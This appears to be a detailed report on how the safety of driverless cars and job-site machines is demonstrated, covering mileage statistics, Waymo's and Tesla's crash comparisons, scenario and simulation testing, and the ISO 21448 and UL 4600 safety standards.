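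The human rate has risen since then. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at about 1.34 for 2022, and NHTSA's early estimate for 2024 was 1.20. The 2024 rate would lower the requirement to 250 million miles.

The claim takes the fewest miles to support if nobody dies. With one death, the same claim at the 2013 rate takes about 435 million miles, and with two it takes about 578 million. Showing that a car is better than human drivers can take far more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the car's true death rate were 20 per cent below that of human drivers, a developer would need about 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of proving the difference. Injuries take fewer miles to test because they are more common. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

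### New software, new city

The formula works only if the system and the way people use it stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini stating this assumption explicitly. The formula also assumes that each mile is independent of the others. Robotaxi services violate all of these assumptions.

A software update can introduce a fault that earlier driving could not have revealed. Waymo's August 2025 release may have introduced one involving school buses. Waymo's fleet drives over 4 million miles a week. If it received new software every six weeks (a hypothetical interval), each version would cover about 24 million miles. Even if no one died, those miles would rule out only death rates above 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than eleven times the rate for human drivers in 2013.

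Discarding all the miles driven with earlier versions would be too strict. The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* points out that each revision closely resembles the one before, so tests of the old version still provide some evidence about the new one. But nobody has a formula for how much weight to give those tests.

Moving to a new city changes the driving conditions even if the software stays the same. Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by June 2026 and reports 100 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries there than human drivers would have had, meaning none. But human drivers would be expected to have only about two such crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than them would have about a 15 per cent chance of recording none.

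Miles are not independent either, because one unusual event can affect many cars at once. Twelve of Waymo's first 13 entries into closed freeway lanes happened on two days, and the San Francisco power cut contributed to more than a thousand long stops in a single day. Ten million miles driven without a power cut provide very little evidence of how the cars will handle one.

### Counting the failures seen only once

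A log of test driving can also help estimate how often a system will fail in ways nobody has seen yet. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of failure types seen exactly once divided by the miles driven.

*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) explains why this works. If one mile contains a type of failure that appears nowhere else in the log, that failure would have been new to anyone who had only the other miles. Checking every mile this way finds exactly the types that occurred once, so the share of miles containing them estimates the chance that the next mile will bring a new type of failure.

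The imaginary System B, which kept failing in new ways, had about 100 failures in 100 million miles. If all 100 were different, the estimate is 100 divided by 100 million, or one new type of failure per million miles, which is the same as its overall failure rate. System A had ten types of failure that each occurred about ten times, so its estimate would almost certainly be zero.

The answer depends on what counts as a type of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting a failure as new if the existing fixes wouldn't have dealt with it. Some of Waymo's entries into closed lanes after its June remedy might well be new by that test.

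Their main concern is a developer who keeps checking the estimate and stops testing as soon as it looks good. That developer may simply have stopped at a lucky moment. Li and colleagues avoid this with an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance of a new type of failure is below some threshold *u*. After each trial, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(*u* − *x*)

where *x* is 1 if the trial produced a new type of failure and 0 if it didn't, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. While the true chance is *u* or higher, the gambler can't expect to gain. The probability of ever reaching 20 times the starting money in that period is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler does get there, the developer can stop testing with 95 per cent confidence that the chance has fallen below *u*, however often anyone has looked. Li and colleagues' full method combines many such gamblers, who start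 at different times and make bets of different sizes.

This method does not reduce the amount of test driving that developers need. A gambler who bets the maximum from the start and never sees a new type of failure has (1 + *u*)^*n* times the original money after *n* trials. Reaching 20 times the original money takes about 3/*u* trials, which matches the earlier figure of 3/*R*. Systems that keep failing in new ways need far more trials. In a test on records of AI coding agents, Li and colleagues needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new type of failure was below 10 per cent. About 30 would have been enough if no new types had appeared.

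The method also requires test cases drawn from the conditions the system will face in use, or a known relationship between the two. A company entering a new city rarely has either. A low estimate also does not indicate how bad the next new failure will be.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

The strongest evidence from actual driving comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those human drivers would have had over the same distance.

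| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts here are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals use an exact Poisson calculation, a standard method for counts of rare events. They treat the human crash rate as known, so they cover only chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, not errors in that benchmark.

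That benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this increase, human drivers would have had about 696 injury crashes, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

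The largest reduction was at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. But Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, compared with a ratio of one to one for human drivers. Abrupt braking could make a car more likely to be hit, though Jang saw no sign of it in the data.

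Waymo researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in peer-reviewed papers. The first covered 7.1 million miles and reported 80 per cent fewer injury crashes. A later paper covered 56.7 million miles and, according to Waymo's summary, found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists.

Outside researchers have also found a large reduction in crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study not yet published in a journal, compared Waymo with human drivers on crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Over nearly 50 million miles between July 2021 and December 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower.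 For injury crashes, the reduction was 81 per cent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

### What the comparison leaves open

The results for individual cities are much less settled. Carrier Management (2026) reports that IIHS found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo had 4 per cent more. Waymo's injury figures show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90 per cent) than in Phoenix (71 per cent). The studies cover different periods and types of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that IIHS's San Francisco result may reflect inconsistent standards for which crashes are reportable. Waymo's injury rate is similar in both cities, so most of the difference in its figures comes from the human benchmark, which is more than three times higher in San Francisco.

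Empty cars also complicate comparisons with human drivers. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger, so there were fewer people to hurt. In the crashes Jang compared, people were injured in 28 per cent of the driverless ones and 66 per cent of the human ones. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the driverless injury rate to 44 per cent, which narrows the gap by about 42 per cent.

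Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The airbag argument is good because the reduction in crashes that set off airbags is also 82 per cent. Empty seats may make the injury figures look somewhat better, but they can't account for most of the difference.

The human drivers in the benchmark also include drunk people and drivers of old cars. A separate study of insurance claims, by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, accounts for the age of the cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). No comparable study isolates sober, attentive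 drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

The published comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes, and covers cities with little snow. It pools every software release since the service began. Waymo defends this by noting that recent miles make up most of the total and that researchers pool different versions of automatic braking in the same way. Pooling is a reasonable way to estimate the benefit so far, but it can't show whether the latest release is as safe as the average.

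### Deaths, and evidence that arrives after release

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths. At the 2013 national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. Waymo also cannot use the formula for a record with no deaths, at least if it counts deaths regardless of fault. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died.

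Observers disagree about how much further Waymo must drive to prove that its cars are safe. In the *New York Times*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin likened Waymo's record after about 100 million miles to a clinical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment clearly works. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) rejects that interpretation. Much of the disagreement comes from which outcome is measured and how large an improvement is expected. Slotkin's comparison is fair for injuries. For deaths, RAND's estimate of 11 billion miles assumes that driverless cars are only 20 per cent better than human drivers. If Waymo's true death rate were 80 per cent below the 2013 human rate, the company would have an 87 per cent chance of showing that its rate was lower than the human one after about 580 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, it would reach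 that total around the end of 2027.

This evidence comes from miles driven in Waymo's service, so it could not have existed before the service launched. Before launching a service, developers mostly test with a trained driver at the wheel who takes over when something goes wrong, and engineers must then work out whether the car would have crashed without the takeover. Waymo describes its crash statistics as a check made after the fact, and relies on other tests to approve each new release. Kalra and Paddock concluded in 2016 that test driving alone could not establish safety in advance, and recommended adding simulation, scenario tests and limited pilot services.

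### Tesla's miles between crashes

Tesla's figures look even better than Waymo's at first. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, one per 993,000 miles for Teslas driven without it, and a US average of one per 702,000 miles.

Critics object that these numbers come from different kinds of driving. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways. Drivers who crash once per million miles on motorways and three times per million in cities would average two if they split their driving evenly. If they used a system that had no effect on crashes, and 90 per cent of the miles they drove with it on were on motorways, they would average 1.2 crashes per million of those miles, or 40 per cent fewer. Teslas are also newer than the average American car,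 and their owners aren't typical drivers.

Tesla has addressed some of these objections. It counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on in the five seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the driver takes over at the last moment. In November 2025 it also began publishing separate figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), claiming seven times fewer major collisions and, off highways, five times fewer collisions. The off-highway figure partly accounts for road type, but drivers still choose which streets and what weather to use the system in.

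A larger problem is that a person supervises Tesla's system. If a system would crash every 100,000 miles on its own and its driver prevented 98 per cent of those crashes, they would crash once every 5 million miles. Tesla's figures may be good evidence about the system and driver together, but they can't show how often the car would crash without a driver. The crash count is also uncertain, given the gaps in crash data that Tesla reported to NHTSA. Waymo publishes the federal report number of every crash it counts, so outsiders can check its figures, whereas Tesla publishes mainly totals.

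### Few hours on job sites

Job sites have no equivalent of Waymo's comparison. The federal crash reports that IIHS and Jang used cover public roads, and nobody publishes a human benchmark for measures such as injuries per hour of excavator work. Mining has the longest record, and Caterpillar reports that its driverless haul trucks have covered hundreds of millions of kilometres. But those trucks run on private roads, and outsiders can't check the figures against a matched group of human drivers.

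Other machines have logged far fewer hours. Burro advertises more than a million hours for its farm robots. Even if nobody had been seriously hurt in a million hours, that record would rule out only rates above three serious injuries per million hours. Showing that the rate is below one per 10 million hours would take 30 million hours without a serious injury, or 150 years for 100 machines that each work 2,000 hours a year.

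## How can rare situations be tested on purpose?

Developers can find a rare situation in a recording, build it in a simulator or stage it on a test track, then repeat it as often as they like. This is much faster than waiting for it to occur during test driving, which can take millions of miles or hours. But it adds two sources of error, because the test may reward the wrong behaviour and the artificial situation may differ from the real one.

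### One recorded path, several good ones

The method that takes the fewest resources is an open-loop test on a recorded clip. The usual measure is distance error, the average distance between the positions the model plans and those the recorded car reached.

Suppose a bus has broken down in the lane and the recorded driver stopped two metres behind it. One model plans to pass the bus safely and ends up 25 metres beyond the recorded car. Another plans to stop 2.5 metres beyond the recorded car, which would put it half a metre into the bus. The second model has a much smaller distance error, because distance error treats the recorded path as the only correct one.

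Xu and colleagues proposed an alternative, the Rater Feedback Score, for the rare clips that Waymo mined from its logs. A trained rater marks the moment when the car has to make a decision. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths, software narrows these to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12, and the rater picks three, including at least one that is good driving. Each path starts with 10 points and loses two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency.

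A model's path earns the same points as the rated path it follows if it stays within set limits. At normal speeds, these are 1 metre to the side and 4 metres ahead or behind after three seconds, and 1.8 metres to the side and 7.2 metres ahead or behind after five. Outside those limits, the score falls quickly. A path that is 1.2 metres to the side of a 10-point path after three seconds gets 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3, for that time. The final score is the average for the two times and cannot be lower than 4.

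In Waymo's 2025 challenge, the six models that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored between 7.54 and 7.99. Across 19 entries, models with smaller distance errors tended to get better ratings, but the correlation was weak. For example, WayNet had one of the smallest errors but was rated lower than most of the others, while HMVLM had one of the highest ratings despite a larger error than many.

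The top model, Poutine, used the Rater Feedback Score as its reward during training. AutoVLA, which used distance error as its reward, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the Rater Feedback Score is the better reward, but the two models also learned from different data, and Poutine was evaluated on the same score it was trained to maximize.

The minimum score of 4 can hide serious failures. A path that hits a pedestrian can get the same 4 as a safe path that the rater didn't choose. A model that scores 9 on 70 per cent of clips and 4 on the rest has the same average, 7.5, as a model that scores 7.5 on every clip, but the first could be far more dangerous.

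### Deciding which rules apply

Other open-loop scores check a planned path against fixed rules. A common one, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), includes rules on collisions, lane keeping, progress and comfort. It needs no human ratings, but it penalises a driver who crosses a line to get round roadworks.

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to select which of seven rules should count in a given scene. Ordinary software then applies those rules, because language models are poor at judging exact distances. If a path scores 1 for avoiding collisions, 1 for progress and 0 for lane keeping, with equal weights, the average is 0.67. If the model excludes lane keeping because it doesn't apply, the score is 1.

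The researchers tested DriveJudge on 1,083 short clips of human driving that people had labelled reasonable or unreasonable. They measured how often each scoring method ranked a reasonable clip above an unreasonable one, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The result was 58 per cent for EPDMS and 79 per cent for DriveJudge. This comparison disadvantages EPDMS because the researchers deliberately collected clips in which its rules gave human drivers low scores.

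A second test used 862 pairs of paths from another dataset. DriveJudge picked the path people preferred in 83 per cent of pairs, and EPDMS did so in 57 per cent. Distance error matched people's choice in 71 per cent, so it is a crude guide, but it did better than the fixed rules of EPDMS.

A judge that can switch rules off can also give a high score to bad driving. If it misclassified a closed lane as a permitted detour, it could give full marks to a car heading for a road crew. Sun and colleagues tested DriveJudge only on open-loop data, so they haven't shown that a better score on that data means fewer crashes when the car's mistakes build up.

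### From one scenario to thousands of cases

Scenario testing starts with a type of situation, such as another car cutting in on a motorway. Engineers describe it with parameters, for example the gap between the cars, the difference in speed, how quickly the other car changes lanes, how wet the road is and how hard the other car then brakes. This description, with a range for each parameter, is called a logical scenario. Engineers then choose one value for each parameter to get a concrete case they can run in a simulator or on a test track.

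Each case needs a pass criterion, and "no collision" is often too simple because some collisions can't be avoided. Suppose another car cuts in while travelling 10 metres per second slower than the tested car, which reacts in half a second and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. The gap shrinks by 5 metres before the tested car brakes and by about 8 more while it brakes, so a gap of less than 13 metres ends in a collision whatever the software does. For such cases, engineers can compare the impact speed with that of a simulated attentive human driver, as Waymo did after its car hit a child in Santa Monica. Cases with gaps just above 13 metres are the most informative, because small differences between two software versions change the result.

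Coverage is the share of the possible cases that the tests include. Five parameters with ten values each produce 100,000 cases. Testing every pair of values together takes only a little over 100 cases, but those tests could miss a failure that requires three particular values at once. Even complete coverage can't reveal a failure that depends on a condition the engineers didn't list, such as glare.

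To estimate crash risk from a pass rate, developers also need to know how often each test case occurs on real roads. If a car fails 2 per cent of its cases, the situations it fails in might occur every day or once in a century.

### Making a rare failure common

Suppose a car crashes only when another vehicle cuts in very close and then brakes hard. A cut-in that close happens in one motorway trip in 10,000, and hard braking follows in one in 100 of those cases, so the crash probability is one in a million per trip. If *k* crashes are observed, the estimate of that probability has a relative random error of about 1/√*k*. Reducing the error to 10 per cent therefore takes about 100 crashes, or 100 million simulated trips.

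Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous events more common in the simulator. It then corrects for the change by weighting each simulated run by its natural probability divided by its probability in the simulator.

| | Natural frequencies | Biased simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Close cut-in | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Hard braking after a close cut-in | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Crash | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
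| Weight of each crash | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| Trips needed for about 100 crashes | 100 million | 10,000 |

In the biased simulator, 10,000 trips produce about 100 crashes. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a crash, so the estimate is 0.01 crashes in 10,000 trips, or one crash per million trips.

The best-known demonstration is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, which Shuo Feng and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained simulated drivers to behave naturally most of the time and to make a dangerous manoeuvre when it was likely to matter. They removed uneventful moments from the data to make this training practical. Testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with natural traffic. They also used the method on test tracks, where a real driverless car responded to simulated vehicles.

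The method needs an accurate model of natural traffic to calculate the weights. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, also from 2023 and by several of the same researchers, addresses that problem. Its simulated traffic reproduced real rates of crashes and near misses, and ordinary speeds and gaps between vehicles. Both papers deal with how road users move, so they don't give a probability for a flooded road or a burning lorry.

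If the assumed frequencies are wrong, the estimate is wrong by the same factor. If close cut-ins actually happen once in 2,000 trips, the true crash risk is five times the estimate. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. The events may also be linked. If drivers who cut in very close brake hard one time in ten, the risk is ten times the estimate. Developers can correct these mistakes by recalculating the weights for the stored runs, without repeating them. But they may have no good data on how often the rarest situations happen.

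Making the wrong conditions common can make the estimate worse. Suppose the car has a second fault that also occurs naturally once in a million trips, but the biased simulator triggers it only once in 100 million. A test of 10,000 trips will almost certainly miss it. The estimate will then be half the true risk, with a small margin of error that makes it look reliable. If the fault does appear, its weight is 100, so that single crash raises the estimate to about one in 100. Importance sampling therefore works best for failures that engineers already know how to provoke.

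### What happens when the car's mistakes build up

In a closed-loop simulator, a small steering error changes the next camera image, and the driving system has to recover from it.

*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares models on NAVSIM, a set of open-loop tests, and in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator from Nvidia. The AlpaSim test used 433 scenes reconstructed from real recordings. A model failed a scene if it caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least four metres from the route. The paper also reports results from HUGSIM, another closed-loop simulator, which the researchers did not use in any of their own training.

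| Model | NAVSIM score (out of 100) | AlpaSim scenes failed (of 433) | HUGSIM score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 217 | 0.322 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 245 | 0.461 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 299 | 0.280 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 63 | 0.457 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 35 | 0.460 |

DrivoR had the best open-loop score and failed half of the AlpaSim scenes. The two models with the lowest open-loop scores failed the fewest, but only those two had been trained in AlpaSim. Gao and colleagues caution that the other models failed partly because the images were unfamiliar. They also used these 433 scenes to choose the final design of their own model, Lao Siji, which favours it in the comparison.

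The models that hadn't trained in a closed loop failed most often by leaving the road or the route, and much less often through frontal collisions. An open-loop test barely measures this weakness because it puts the car back on the recorded path before every new plan.

In this test, AlpaSim's traffic only replayed the recording. If the simulated car stopped as the human driver had but set off slightly later, the vehicle behind would not react and could hit it. Waymo uses the term "closed loop" for a stricter test in which the surrounding traffic also responds.

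### A tornado, an elephant and a flooded street

Waymo (2026) introduced its World Model in February. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments, and produces both camera images and lidar measurements. Engineers can change a scene with a written request, rearrange the road and the other vehicles, or make the car take a different route from the recorded one. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into simulated camera and lidar data, showing what a Waymo's sensors would record in the same place. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a lorry facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

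Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied set of videos, so the World Model can generate things that Waymo's fleet has never recorded. This solves part of the problem of rare data, but things in a generated scene can look right and still behave wrongly. For example, a simulated elephant could walk in a way no real elephant does. Waymo's announcement doesn't include measurements of how closely the simulated scenes, or the car's behaviour in them, match reality.

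One of the February examples shows a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in still water. It is unclear from the announcement, which came about two months before the San Antonio incident, whether Waymo had tested its driving software on such scenes. A simulator that generates only images and lidar points can test whether a car stops for water, but showing what happens if the car drives on requires a separate model of depth, current and buoyancy.

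Simulated tests also need a way to judge the driving. Waymo says it drives tens of billions of miles in simulation, too many for people to review, so it uses an AI critic to pick out unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable driving. If the critic wrongly rates driving between cones as acceptable, simulating more roadworks won't expose the fault.

### Roadworks from 17 cities

*Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) builds a closed-loop test for roadworks from dashcam videos. Video from a single moving camera doesn't show the true size of a scene, so the software matches each video to Google Street View images with known locations. It then places the road, vehicles, cones and barriers in a 3D scene. The collection has 4,244 scenes from 17 American cities.

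To find reconstruction errors without checking every scene by hand, the researchers replayed each human driver's path in the simulator, using an independent map. None of the drivers had crashed, so a low driving score probably meant a mistake in the scene or the map. They kept the 2,201 scenes that scored above 90 out of 100.

The planners in the table were trained or tuned on ordinary driving. They received the exact positions of everything in the scene, so their results don't depend on cameras or lidar. Other traffic didn't react to them.

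| Planner | Type | Score (out of 100) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 4.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 51.8% |
| Pluto, learned part only | Learned | 32.7 | 10.5% |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 53.0 | 2.2% |
| Pluto, complete | Learned, with safety rules | 57.5 | 4.7% |

Even with perfect perception, the best planner scored 57.5, and the planners often failed to make the lane changes that the roadworks required. This suggests that interpreting cones is a separate problem from detecting them. PlanTF had a low collision rate, but it mostly made little progress, so the low rate is not evidence of good driving.

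The scoring again treats a single recorded drive as the only right answer, because it allows a planner to use only the lanes that the human driver used. When the researchers allowed every lane on the map, the complete Pluto's score rose to 68.8. Some of its driving outside the human's lanes may have been in closed lanes, which deserved the penalty, but some may have been in open lanes that the human hadn't chosen.

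The automatic check may also remove difficult scenes. Ghosh and colleagues note that recorded human driving averages only 85 on an established set of hard cases, below their cut-off, so some of the 2,043 rejected scenes are probably good reconstructions of unusual roadworks.

### Giving the other road users instructions

Replayed traffic can't respond to the car being tested, and simulated road users that follow simple rules behave predictably. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang et al., 2026) instead uses a language model to control individual road users. Each has a written role, such as a person moving a traffic cone. Every two seconds, the model receives a description and a picture of the surroundings and chooses an action, which the simulator turns into movement. The resulting benchmark, SemanticPlan, has over 230 scenarios of more than 50 types.

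One part tests whether a car can make progress without causing a collision. The best of eight planners, PDM Hybrid, scored 0.65 out of 1, and the worst scored 0.24. Another part includes instructions from traffic police and situations in which the car should or shouldn't sound its horn. Adding a language model to a simple rule-based planner raised its score on this part from 0.35 to 0.39. When the researchers also let the language model order stops, the car entered forbidden areas much less often but made so little progress that the score fell to 0.31.

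Gu and colleagues also checked how the simulated people behaved, which many such studies don't do. In ten types of scenario with a clear goal, the people did what their role required 89 per cent of the time. In the other 11 per cent, the car faced a different test from the one intended. The simulated people also moved about twice as fast as people in the real recordings (2.0 metres per second compared with 1.0), though some of their roles may have required them to hurry.

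Simulating people who react to the car is slow. Generating their reactions during the test took about 15 hours for one planner, so the collision tests used movements generated in advance and took 1.5 hours. People in those tests can't react to the car, so a pedestrian who would have jumped back keeps walking.

### How does anyone know the simulator is right?

The most convincing way to check a simulator is to run the same situations in simulation and in reality, then compare the outcomes. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation* (2025) did this for robot arms that packed soft toys, threaded rope and pushed blocks. Success rates in simulation correlated strongly with real ones, and both realistic images and realistic physics mattered. Failed attempts at these tabletop tasks do little harm, so researchers can repeat the tasks many times. Motorway crashes are too dangerous to repeat often enough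 for a comparable measurement with cars.

Developers of driving simulators often compare one simulator with another instead. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran four driving models through 501 scenes in two simulators, one that reconstructs the recorded scene and OmniDreams, which generates video. The four models ranked in the same order in both, and the researchers conclude that OmniDreams is "a faithful proxy of the real world".

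That conclusion is too strong. The comparison included no outcomes from real roads, and three of the four models were the same system with four, two and one cameras, so their order was easy to predict. A correct ranking is also weak evidence of absolute risk, because a simulator that missed half of every model's failures could still rank the models perfectly.

In the study, the two simulators' videos were about equally realistic near the recorded path. Further away, the reconstructed images deteriorated sharply because the original cameras had not recorded the road from those positions, while the generated video deteriorated much less. Rare events often force a car to swerve or stop where the recorded driver didn't, so reconstruction is weakest in the cases that matter most. Generated video fills in the unrecorded parts of the scene with plausible detail, which may not match what was there.

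Timing can also distort a test. OmniDreams generates video in short batches, so the researchers let the driving models update their plans only every 533 milliseconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels more than seven metres in that time. The delay might hardly affect ordinary driving but could turn a near miss into a collision.

Gao and colleagues' comparison shows why testing in one simulator isn't enough. Lao Siji failed 35 scenes in AlpaSim, where it had been trained, and WA-JEPA failed 245, but the two were level in HUGSIM. Lao Siji's training did help it in HUGSIM, where the system it was based on had scored only 0.182, but much of its lead over WA-JEPA was specific to AlpaSim.

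Some rare situations are never simulated because the simulator can't represent them, and others because simulating them would take too much computing power. OmniDreams normally needs a box marking the position of every moving object, so an animal painted into the first image without a box may become distorted or behave inconsistently. The researchers had to train a special version to handle such objects. Xu and colleagues used an open-loop test for Waymo's rare clips because realistic sensor simulation would have needed too much computing power. A high pass rate can therefore mean either that the car handles rare situations well or that the test left out the strangest ones.

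### What a test track adds

On a test track, the brakes, tyres and sensors are real. In night-time tests, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that two cars did worse when a dummy pedestrian wore reflective strips. A simulator would have produced this result only if its designers had modelled how the strips affect the camera and its software.

Track tests are slow. One run every ten minutes, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, comes to 12,000 runs, about an eighth of the 100,000 cases in the cut-in example. Test dummies also don't reproduce human behaviour such as making eye contact or changing direction unexpectedly, and nobody can safely stage a multi-lorry crash at full speed. Adding simulated traffic to a real car's inputs, as Feng and colleagues did, removes some of the danger but doesn't test whether the car's sensors would detect those vehicles.

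Track tests can also correct a simulator's estimate of the failure rate. Suppose a developer runs 200 randomly chosen cases both on the track and in simulation. The real car fails 6 per cent of them, and the simulated car fails 8 per cent. Over 100,000 cases, the simulated car fails 10 per cent. The 200 cases were evidently easier than average by about 2 percentage points, so a better estimate of the real failure rate is 6 + (10 − 8) = 8 per cent. If real and simulated results have a correlation of 0.9, this method needs about a fifth as many track runs as track testing alone to reach the same precision. It helps much less with very rare failures, because 200 cases may not include any.

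Job-site machines are well suited to physical tests. They move slowly, and soil is hard to simulate because its behaviour changes with moisture and packing. A developer can fence off a field, dig a trench, raise dust with a lorry and pull a dummy in a hard hat across an excavator's path.

Staging a dangerous situation also takes much less time than waiting for it to happen. Suppose workers step into an excavator's path once every 1,000 working hours, and the machine stops in time in all of 12,000 staged tests. When no test fails, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence, at three divided by the number of tests. Here that is one failure in 4,000 encounters, or one in four million working hours. Showing the same thing in ordinary operation would take 12 million hours without a failure.

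The shortcut works only if the dummy resembles real workers and the 1,000-hour figure is right. A site's owner can check that figure from the machine's recordings. But workers also crouch behind pallets and carry sheets of plywood that hide their legs, and each of these situations needs its own tests.

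## What evidence must developers show before and after release?

US federal law doesn't require a company to show anyone its test results before it puts an ordinary-looking driverless car on public roads. In the European Union and China, officials must approve the system first. Two voluntary standards, ISO 21448 and UL 4600, set out how to judge whether the tests are enough, and the newest laws draw heavily on them.

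### Hazards that nobody has found yet

ISO 26262, the older safety standard for cars, covers parts that break, while ISO 21448, known as SOTIF, covers performance limits and foreseeable misuse. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) links these directly to long-tail risks. SOTIF sorts driving scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether the system would behave dangerously in them.

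| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Following a car on a dry, straight road | Deep floodwater, after a car has driven into it |
| Unknown | A carnival float that no test included but the car would avoid | Worn lane paint on wet concrete under a low sun, if the car would misread it and nobody has checked |

A triggering condition is the feature of a scenario that sets off the unsafe behaviour. When a Waymo drove on after an officer had told it to stop, the triggering condition was the traffic that briefly hid the officer. The functional insufficiency was that the car stopped obeying the officer's signal once it could no longer see the officer. Engineers who record only "officer at junction" would leave out the traffic that blocked the car's view.

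Developers aim to shrink both hazardous boxes in the table. For a known hazard, they can change the software, narrow the operational design domain (ODD) or improve the warning to the driver. They search for unknown hazards through test driving, simulation and data mining. Finding one moves it up a row, from unknown to known, but doesn't improve safety until someone fixes it.

The developer must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, for example because injuries will be no more frequent than with attentive human drivers. ISO 21448 leaves the developer to choose and justify that criterion. The argument is weakest for unknown hazards, because an empty list may mean that none exist or that nobody looked hard enough. The table also applies to only one version of the software, since an update can make a harmless scenario hazardous.

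### A safety case for flooded roads

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case. It sets no pass mark, but it lists hazards and common mistakes that the safety case must address and calls for an independent assessor to check it. The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that new UN rules for driverless vehicles also emphasise a safety case and prescribe no single performance figure.

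Suppose a developer claims that, on 40 mph roads in San Antonio, its cars do not enter water they cannot safely cross. A sketch of the case for this claim might look like this.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator clears flood-prone roads when a warning arrives | Records of past warnings and how quickly the cars left | A flood that arrived before its warning |
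| The car detects water in time to stop | Track tests and recorded clips, by day and by night | Much shorter detection range in muddy water |
| The car stops unless it has good evidence that the water is shallow | 300 staged approaches to deep water, with no entries | One car that flags deep water and drives on |
| The car stops where other drivers can avoid it | Simulated stops on every flood-prone road | A stop just beyond a bend |

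The second step must include a number, such as the distance at which the car has to detect water. A car at 40 mph that reacts in half a second and slows by 4 metres per second every second on a wet road needs about 49 metres to stop, so detecting water at 45 metres isn't enough.

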